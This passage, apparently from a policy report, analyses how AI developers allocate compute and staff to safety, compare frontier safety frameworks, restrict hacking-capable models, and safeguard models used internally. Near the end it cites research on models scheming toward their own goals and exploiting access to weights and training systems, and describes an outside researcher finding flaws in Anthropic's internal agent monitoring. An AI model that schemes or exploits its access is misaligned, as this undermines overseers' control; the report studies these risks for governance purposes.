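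Anthropic calls these figures conservative. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, explains that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, serves both aims because it improves the product and makes the model easier to control. How a company classifies such work can affect its reported safety share more than the work itself does. If, to use invented numbers, 6% of research compute served only safety, 10% served both aims and 84% served only capability, the company could report a safety share of either 6% or 16% without changing any project.

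The 6% is safety's share of the compute used for all of Anthropic's AI research, while the 12% is its share for only the AI-driven part, so the two figures don't form a range. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the research compute, for example, safety's share of the remaining three quarters would be 4%. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, describes the figures as 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes the 12% to be the share of compute that AI-driven research used for any purpose. Reuters, Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) all treat the 12% as a safety share, so that reading is more likely to be right.

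Business Today reports that Anthropic called compute an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people. The figures are for a single week, so they can't show a trend. Because they cover research, they presumably exclude the classifiers that screen customers' requests to Claude, which are among the company's main safeguards for the public.

By OpenAI's figure, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company monitors its riskiest work and says it won't bill customers for this. OpenAI therefore pays for the monitoring itself and has a financial reason to keep the monitored share of its work small.

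To turn the overhead into a share of total compute, an outsider would need to know how much of its work OpenAI monitors. If the monitored fraction is x, monitoring takes up

0.2x / (1 + 0.2x)

of the total. This is about 2% if OpenAI monitors a tenth of its work, 9% if it monitors half and 17% if it monitors everything.

| Published figure | What it counts | Percentage of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
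| OpenAI, 20% (2023) | Compute promised for superalignment over four years | The compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 |
| Anthropic, 6% (2026) | Safety work during one week | Compute for all AI research and development |
| Anthropic, 12% (2026) | Safety work during the same week | Compute for AI-driven research and development |
| OpenAI, about 20% (2026) | Monitoring of the riskiest work | Compute used by the monitored work itself |

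These percentages have different bases, so they can't be added or ranked. OpenAI's monitoring figure doesn't show that the company kept its 2023 promise, because the promise was for research on future systems and the monitoring is part of running present ones. The figures of 20% for OpenAI and 6% for Anthropic also don't show that OpenAI spends more on safety, because Anthropic monitors its own agents too and the table doesn't include any overhead for that.

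*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was moving resources towards safety while it paused frontier training. In September, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the compute shifted to safety at 5% to 10%. This range doesn't show how much of its compute OpenAI spends on safety in total, because a company that moves 5% of its compute to safety could have started from 1% or from 15%.

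Percentages can also hide how fast total spending is growing. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. One per cent of that is $500 million. If safety's share halved in a year when total spending tripled, spending on safety would still rise by 50 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the dangers grow.

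### How OpenAI rations compute

At OpenAI, researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to run experiments. As the company concentrated on its chatbot, researchers who didn't work on large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) often had their requests refused or got too little compute to test their ideas, according to several people close to OpenAI cited in the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from February 2026. Teams working on Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected because their projects seemed less relevant to ChatGPT.

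Competition had made compute more valuable elsewhere in OpenAI. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. In the previous section's model, the higher value of compute raises c, the cost of a unit of safety, for every team that uses the same chips, because OpenAI can't use the credits that go to safety experiments to catch up with Google.

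Chen rejected the report's account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, including hundreds of projects that extended beyond any single product. Chen would know, since he helps decide which ideas get compute and has had to rank about 300 internal projects, according to Core Memory's podcast interview with him, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). But his reply is compatible with much of what the employees said, because most of the compute could go to long-term research on language models while researchers in other fields get almost nothing.

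OpenAI's leaders also had technical reasons for some refusals. Jerry Tworek, who led work on the reasoning of OpenAI's models, left in January after leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff. People familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing model design was more promising. After OpenAI shut down its video product, Brockman told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company was concentrating on text models because he expects them to lead to human-level AI. A project can lose its credits because it earns too little or because leaders don't believe it will work, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone.

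The report is only indirect evidence about safety, because none of the refused projects it describes is clearly a safety project. It shows that a few executives decide who gets compute, and that teams were at a disadvantage if their work wasn't closely related to the flagship product, ChatGPT. Safety research on language models might therefore do well under this system. A safety team for a minor product would do worse, at least if it had to draw on the same credits.

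Working on a company's flagship product doesn't guarantee that safety staff get what they need. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on model policy, left for Anthropic around the same time. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of people who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, which then had about 800 million users. The report doesn't mention whether Vallone had asked for compute or staff, so her case doesn't show that OpenAI refused them.

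### Spending by deployment

Almost no company publishes how much it spends on safety for each deployment, which outsiders would need to know to tell whether it allocates safety resources by risk. The figures from Glass.ai and Anthropic are totals for whole companies or areas of research. OpenAI's overhead figure comes closer because it applies to particular work, but it is only a rough average.

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending by Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, has no category for safety. It divides spending into compute for research and development, other compute, staff, and everything else, and Epoch can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs with the available data. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Listed companies have to publish regular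 accounts, but these usually show research and development as a single expense, so the listing alone is unlikely to reveal what Anthropic spends on safety.

Public scorecards don't show how much staff and compute AI companies devote to safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index and sends them a questionnaire beforehand. Of the 34 questions in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), 16 concern whistleblowing and six concern safety tests by outsiders before release. The questions about tests apply only to each company's most capable public model, so the answers can't show whether a cheaper product or an internal model got the same attention. Companies may also skip questions. When asked which outside organisations had tested its model, Anthropic replied with links to documents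 it had already published.

### Proposals for measuring safety spending

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a more systematic set of measurements. The paper is mainly about what happens as AI takes over more of the research that produces new AI. Several of its metrics would also help to measure safety spending, including the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and the capital share, which is the part of research spending that goes to things like chips instead of people. Chan and colleagues consider these three relatively straightforward for companies to track. Recording how researchers divide their time would take somewhat more effort, but it could answer Anthropic's objection that people in many teams work on safety.

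The paper also recommends that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, for example through staff surveys. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety may benefit less because progress there is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. If AI tools doubled the output of capability researchers but didn't help safety researchers, safety research would fall behind even if its shares of staff and compute stayed the same.

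Companies are unlikely to publish all of this, since rivals can use a breakdown of compute to infer what a company is working on. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could set up confidential reporting and possibly release only industry-wide totals, while independent researchers estimate headcounts and compute from public sources. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but would also hide which companies spend very little.

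The proposals concern research, so even if a company adopted them all, outsiders might still not know how it divides safeguards among its customers. The company would also have to publish the staff time, compute and testing days that safeguards take for each deployment, and any delay they cause. This is difficult when several deployments share a safeguard. Suppose refusal training takes 100 staff hours and protects a chatbot with 99% of the users and a government product with 1%. Dividing the hours by number of users assigns 1 hour to the government product, while dividing them equally assigns it 50, although its protection is the same. It would be more informative to list shared work separately and assign to each deployment only the work done for it alone.

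Companies' figures on safety spending also need to be checked. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its metrics, including how it allocates compute. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. That access would let them examine which projects Anthropic counts as safety work and repeat the calculation for weeks the company didn't choose.

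## Which releases get testing, safeguards and restricted access

Companies rarely publish what they spend on protecting each deployment, but their frontier safety frameworks show which models they intend to test and protect. The rules in these frameworks depend on a model's abilities, and some also depend on what competitors do.

### How a rating sets safeguards

One example is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must analyse a new public model's risks separately only if it considers the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Each new model also comes with a system card, which describes its tests and behaviour.

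The policy has four thresholds. Two, called CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons. A CB-2 model could also help a well-funded team develop a new weapon with effects as bad as COVID-19 or worse, because it could replace a type of specialist that numbers only a few hundred worldwide.

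For a CB-1 model, Anthropic promises to keep at least its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways to get around the safeguards), and security controls. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats early.

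So the higher rating would mainly widen the range of requests the classifiers must cover. That has a commercial cost, since they would probably cover more questions from honest biologists. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. At CB-2, it thinks a developer should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or steal the weights. This would probably require SL4, the second-highest of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't.

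Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and how it affects releases. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The chief executive is also responsible for revenue, so he has to weigh safety against an interest of his own. As a partial check, at least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

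The definition of a threshold matters as much as the tests. In 2025, Anthropic's higher weapons threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current wording, from May 2026, requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. This looks harder to meet, because a model could speed up a weapons team a great deal without replacing its leading specialist. Anthropic said the change made the threshold fit the threat better. That may be true, since a state that already has such specialists gains less from a model than a team that can't find one. But the company made the change two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5, and a developer that can redefine a threshold shortly before a major release has considerable control over the result.

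### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels for each danger. A High capability makes an existing threat significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how each danger could lead to severe harm.

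Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions. METR quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy in its December 2025 survey of company policies.

| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | Lower threshold for biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, automated research | Significant help for people with basic technical training |
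| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, misalignment | Help for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

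Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to allocation by risk because it refers to added expected harm. It is also the hardest to apply, since nobody can observe that quantity. The other two definitions are easier to test. For example, Anthropic has run trials to see how much a Claude model helped novices.

The table also shows that Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet the company's most restrictive release decision so far, on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, was about the model's hacking skills. Anthropic seems to have made that decision on its own judgement, not because a threshold required it. Outsiders who relied on the policy to predict which models Anthropic would restrict would have missed this one.

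In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework so that safeguards cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* both called this a rewrite. The company said it would adapt its safeguards to a model's capabilities, its operating environment and the level of risk, which amounts to a promise to allocate them by risk.

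The existing thresholds stayed in use at first. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate precautions for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When outside customers use it, OpenAI also guards against large-scale misuse. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework itself by then.

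### Smaller models and other harms

Small and incremental models get less scrutiny under rules that depend on a model's abilities. Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report covers models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A model released just after that date could go about seven months without being covered by a Risk Report, unless Anthropic considers it significantly more capable than its predecessors. California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't close this gap, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework only for their frontier models.

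Developers have good reasons to skip some tests. If a new model has almost the same abilities as one already tested, a second full assessment may prevent very little harm. Anthropic also found that requiring a full assessment every three months made teams run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, or sooner after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods).

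The argument is weaker when harm depends on the number of users. Suppose a flagship has 1 million users and a cheaper model has 100 million. The same share of each group wants to commit fraud, and the cheaper model gives each fraudster only a tenth as much help. The cheaper model would still add ten times as much fraud, even though a framework based on capability would give it fewer tests.

The frameworks also cover some kinds of harm more often than others. In METR's overview of twelve companies, eleven frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons and ten explicitly cover cyberattacks or cyber weapons. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation. Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's mention discrimination, and METR lists child sexual exploitation only for Cohere's.

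OpenAI has given the clearest reasons for choosing which dangers to track. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are sensible for disasters that leave no time to react. But whether a risk can be measured has little to do with how harmful it is, so a company that tracks only measurable risks may neglect a serious danger because researchers haven't yet worked out how to test for it.

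Persuasion was the main danger that OpenAI removed from its framework in that update, to be handled by other means. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. The change may be reasonable for ordinary propaganda, which already has many sources. It is harder to defend for a model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, because a company would have to notice that ability early to prepare for it.

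OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own list of priorities a year earlier. The framework also has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes it as focused on specific regulatory obligations, so regulation seems to have led the company to cover manipulation again.

Anthropic leaves non-catastrophic harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Its targets for improving safeguards also focus on weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic completed the goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.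 The method might transfer to other classifiers, but the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons.

An engineered pandemic could kill millions, which justifies much of this priority. But once a company has spent years improving its biological safeguards, an additional engineer may prevent more harm by working on a different danger. None of the three frameworks has a rule for comparing dangers by how much harm additional work would prevent.

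### When a rival has fewer safeguards

Until February 2026, Anthropic's rule for releases didn't depend on its competitors. Under the 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were well below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't introduce them at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this approach on February 24, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on US federal regulation.

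Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

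Anthropic's current policy promises to delay a highly capable model while the company has a significant lead. It also commits Anthropic to match competitors' precautions before going ahead if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a competitor whose safeguards are weak. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model predicts the least safety in this situation, which Anthropic has left to its own judgement.

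OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model without comparable ones, provided that overall risk does not increase, The Decoder reported in April 2025. This condition restricts OpenAI more when fewer attackers would switch to the rival's model. Suppose 100 criminals want help and a rival's unprotected model is available. If all of them would switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards prevent no attacks. If 30 would not, perhaps because OpenAI's model is better, removing the safeguards adds 30 attacks. Rival models are rarely perfect substitutes, so under a strict reading of the condition, OpenAI could seldom remove a safeguard completely.

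But a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to assume that most attackers would switch to a rival's model. The same reasoning can also lower standards across the industry. Once two companies have dropped a safeguard, each can argue that restoring it alone would achieve little, though restoring it together would prevent many attacks. Anthropic has a procedural check on such reasoning. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must also compare the rivals' abilities and safeguards with Anthropic's own.

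Critics disagree about how much harm the February change did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It praises the new Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

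In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the policy change in advance but argues that it broke promises others had relied on. Companies and governments, thezvi says, will now find it harder to trust the next safety agreement. In a second post, thezvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because it rests on flexible arguments and Anthropic can change it at any time.

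Anthropic revised the text four times between April and July 2026. Some revisions tightened it, including one that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A July revision narrowed the threshold for automated research. This mattered within months, because Anthropic's promise to delay applies only to models that cross that threshold.

A model can cross that threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also cross if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. If models normally become 9 times more powerful in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, a doubled pace would make them 9 × 9 = 81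 times more powerful. Under the July revision, steady progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

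On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. The determination counts against the suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July to avoid ever crossing it. It also means that any Risk Report that covers such models and omits important information must get outside review.

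It is less clear whether Anthropic must now delay anything. Its promise applies if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, and the company decides whether the evidence is clear enough. It told investors it was still evaluating the implications. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

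### Less time for testing

Competition can also shorten tests without a change in the written rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. When OpenAI published its new framework shortly afterwards, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company's safety reviews had become significantly shorter since GPT-4, its 2023 flagship. The framework relied on automated tests, supplemented by more detailed reviews.

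Testers whom Axios interviewed in 2026 described a further fall in testing time. This is roughly what one would expect if delay costs a company more for its most valuable models. But better tools may also have shortened the tests. An automated system that outperforms hundreds of people at finding jailbreaks can do in a day what used to take much longer, so the number of days is only a rough measure of how thorough a test is.

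Automation helps less with outside testers, who need time to understand an unfamiliar model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking skills before release. OpenAI had concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, and it began to release the model on September 3. Outside testers who started after the August finding therefore had at most 27 days with the first model that OpenAI considered capable of attacking many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed some of its other work over the same weeks, so it was willing to give up time for safety, but it was not willing to delay Astra's release by much.

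The length of a test is also not a measure of its quality. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times. Omitting them can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the effect on safety to be minimal and said the three extra days had improved the evaluations.

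Some of the most careful safety work now comes after release. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on November 5, and its findings on the models apply as of a date almost four months earlier. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report and hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report. Late reviews can still improve safeguards for the next model, but they can't prevent harm that a model does in its first months, when the company's own tests are the main protection.

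### Who gets restricted models first

Companies have chosen who first gets to use the models most capable of hacking, rather than relying on safeguards alone, so that defenders can repair software flaws before attackers have a comparable model. The benefit depends on how long this head start lasts and on whether the defenders with access maintain the software that most needs repair.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. It instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that about 40 organisations were involved, with Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. Anthropic wanted to give defenders of some of the world's most critical software a head start.

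Anthropic later added about 150 organisations to the programme, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. The article, from a small news site, also says that the earlier partners had identified more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of the flaws have been repaired, and any that haven't will still be dangerous after the head start ends.

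The choice of partners fits allocation by risk fairly well. Hundreds of millions of people use software from Apple or Microsoft, so one repair there protects many who never get access to Mythos. The choice fits allocation by strategic value just as well, because companies of this size are also the customers an AI developer most wants to win. All four named partners are both rich and important to security, so we can't tell from them which explanation is better. A clearer test would be whether Anthropic gave the same access to organisations with critical software but little money, such as a volunteer group that maintains a widely used program.

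Organisations without an invitation had to wait, even if they were trustworthy. Many would have benefited indirectly from fixes to widely used products, but a hospital that depends on old or custom-built software would have benefited much less, because no large partner has a reason to examine that software.

On June 9, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had the Preview (Nolan, 2026). The two models are in the same class, but Fable 5 doesn't offer the public the hacking functions that Anthropic considers dangerous. Anthropic therefore kept those functions restricted while it began to earn money from the model's other abilities.

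The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described this as an answer to how Anthropic could profit from such models without releasing their hacking tools, and reported that Fable 5 came at twice the price. The article doubted that safeguards that block fewer than 5% of sessions can stop serious attacks. But a low percentage doesn't show whether they can. If one session in a thousand is malicious, classifiers that block 5% of sessions could catch every malicious one or block only harmless requests. Judging the safeguards requires knowing what share of dangerous requests gets through.

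Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an estimate of what it lost by holding Mythos back. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in April. If, for example, a general release would have raised revenue by 10% (an invented figure), a nine-week delay would have cost about $520 million. The true cost could be much lower, since customers who wanted Mythos could buy other Claude models in the meantime, and the restriction brought a lot of publicity shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

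Anthropic accepted a costly nine-week delay for Mythos, then its most powerful model, which counts against the idea that delay is always the first safeguard a company gives up for its most valuable models. But Anthropic also believed it was ahead. LeoDex reports that it warned competitors might release similar models within six to twelve months, without the same safety measures. A company with such a lead loses less by waiting than one with a rival close behind, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would do in a close race.

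OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak, a programme that also allows less restrictive cyber safeguards. On August 10, three days after concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI published a post titled "Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policy pages. The title suggests that OpenAI saw a shrinking head start as a reason to give more defenders access, though each additional user also adds a risk of misuse or theft.

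The selection criteria for Daybreak, as for Glasswing, matter more than the number of members. If OpenAI published a list of members and its reasons for accepting or refusing applicants, that would help outsiders tell whether it chooses members by how much critical software they protect or by how much they spend.

Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on September 30. Companies can limit a launch for reasons other than safety, such as having too few chips to serve everyone or wanting to test a product with a few customers. Access that widens as soon as more chips arrive suggests a shortage of computing power. A safety restriction should last until defenders have repaired the flaws or the safeguards have passed their tests, even if the company could serve more customers sooner.

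## Safeguards on models used inside AI companies

AI companies usually use a frontier model internally before customers can. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, but its researchers were already using such models in their work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* During those months, only people inside Anthropic could use the most capable Claude model, and outsiders could see little of what they did with it.

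### How a model speeds up its successor

Anthropic argued to investors in its share prospectus that selling access to a model earns money now, while using it to build the next model can improve everything the company sells later. It wrote that the computing power it devotes to internal use "compounds" its gains, making development ever faster and strengthening its lead, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it would lose to its rivals without it.

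Anthropic also valued its staff's use of Claude at the rates customers pay. This value first exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs (excluding pay in shares) in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The figures are closer to a measure of the revenue Anthropic gave up than of what it gained from the work, assuming it could have sold the same capacity to customers. A company is unlikely to give up that much revenue unless it expects internal use to be worth more.

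In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This means Claude takes the lead under human supervision, a level Anthropic calls AL4. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the models always overrate Claude's role by the same amount, the true share is lower but the rise is real. If Anthropic changed the rating models during those months, part of the rise could come from that change. The figure also doesn't measure how fast the research progresses.

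METR separately investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and reported in November that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. People remained in control of the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

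Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and the technology blog Tech Trenches notes that METR called its evidence from staff very hard to interpret. A twelvefold gain in productivity is also hard to reconcile with a doubled pace of progress, unless staff overestimated the gain or progress is limited by something other than their output.

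Released models alone showed only part of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they were compatible with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Using AI to speed up AI research makes internal use both valuable and dangerous. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, that using AI in its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than its safety measures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports two more specific warnings from the prospectus. A model could pass its flaws on to later models in ways that are hard to detect, and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies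 list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic considers these problems.

### What a model needs before staff can use it

AI companies usually set fewer conditions for employees to use a model than for the public to use it. The table compares typical practice in each case, based on the companies' policies and on the papers by Kwon and Casper and by Charnock and colleagues discussed below.

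| | Before internal use | Before public release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | The company's own checks, at times it chooses | Tests for dangerous capabilities under the company's framework, with results in a system card |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of the model's actions, sometimes with its refusals removed | Classifiers that screen requests and answers |
| Access | Employees, some of whom can change the model's instructions or connect it to other systems | Customers with limited permissions |
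| Outside review | By invitation, often of selected systems or documents | Independent or government testers for some major models, often with little time |
| Disclosure | Confidential summaries where the law requires them, and whatever the company decides to publish | A system card and, in some places, a legally required report |

Some of these differences follow from differences in risk. Kwon and Casper point out that a company controls its own environment and that its users are employees, not anonymous strangers. An employee is less likely than one of a million unknown customers to ask for help with a bomb, and if one does, the company can find out who. Leaving misuse classifiers off an internal model can therefore be consistent with allocation by risk.

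By the same reasoning, internal models need more protection against sabotage, theft and accidents. An internal model may be able to change the company's code and direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper argue that no single check, such as screening the model's output or auditing it periodically, can cover the combined risk of this access. An employee with the right permissions could also cause harm with an internal system, deliberately or through badly written instructions.

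*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, raised several of these dangers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites it on the risks of models scheming to pursue their own goals, models exploiting their access to weights and training systems, and insiders using a powerful model to concentrate power. The Apollo report proposed regular reporting and oversight by third parties. Classifiers that block questions about weapons would do little against any of these dangers.

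Monitoring can do more, and companies have invested in it for internal use. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI prioritized monitoring of its internal deployments, despite the extra computing power this takes. Internal deployment may be the company's most valuable, so this priority could reflect allocation by risk or extra protection, but it is hard to call it an exemption.

Outside review and disclosure are more likely candidates for an exemption, since no other safeguard gives outsiders the same information. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit plans for trials before the trials begin. AI companies can object that reviewers might reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. That risk is a reason to choose reviewers carefully and keep some findings confidential,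 but not to replace outside review with the company's own checks, which aren't independent.

Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had missed. The exercise shows that a skilled outsider can improve internal safeguards in a few weeks, though not how secure the untested systems were.

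### What companies could disclose

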